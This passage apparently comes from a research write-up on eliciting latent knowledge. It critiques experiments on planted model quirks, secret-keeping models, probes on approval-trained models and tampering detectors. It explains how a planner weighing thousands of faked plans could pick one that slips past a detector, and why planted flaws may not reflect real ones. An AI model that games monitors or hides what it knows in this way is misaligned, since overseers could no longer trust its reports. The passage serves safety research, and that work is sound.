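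The planted falsehoods were simple as well. A quirky model follows one rule when it sees certain names, and a secret-keeping model learned its secret in a single round of training. Secrets that develop over long, varied training may be spread more widely through a network. Wen and colleagues' probe failed on models trained on approval, which is early evidence that success with planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted.

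Roger and colleagues' programs were also fixed in advance, so they were not selected for passing the detector, as a planner's chosen plan would be. Suppose a detector misses one fake in a thousand. If a planner considers 10,000 plans that fake the picture, about ten will pass, and if it is told to choose the best-looking plan that passes, it could choose one of them. Testing this would require running a search against the detector and checking what it finds, which Roger and colleagues leave to future work.

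Finally, the models in these experiments probably had the concepts the researchers were looking for. They had learned from human writing about sums, cities and reviews, and the Python vault even contains an object called "Diamond". The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an ontology mismatch. ARC expected its own small test problems to be easy for a similar reason, since the human simulator has no obvious advantage over the direct translator in such small worlds. In a harder version of the Game of Life problem, experimenters could train a predictor on the full grid in a form that people can't read. They would still know whether one object or two had hit the sensors, but the detector would have to find that difference in a predictor that tracks only cells.
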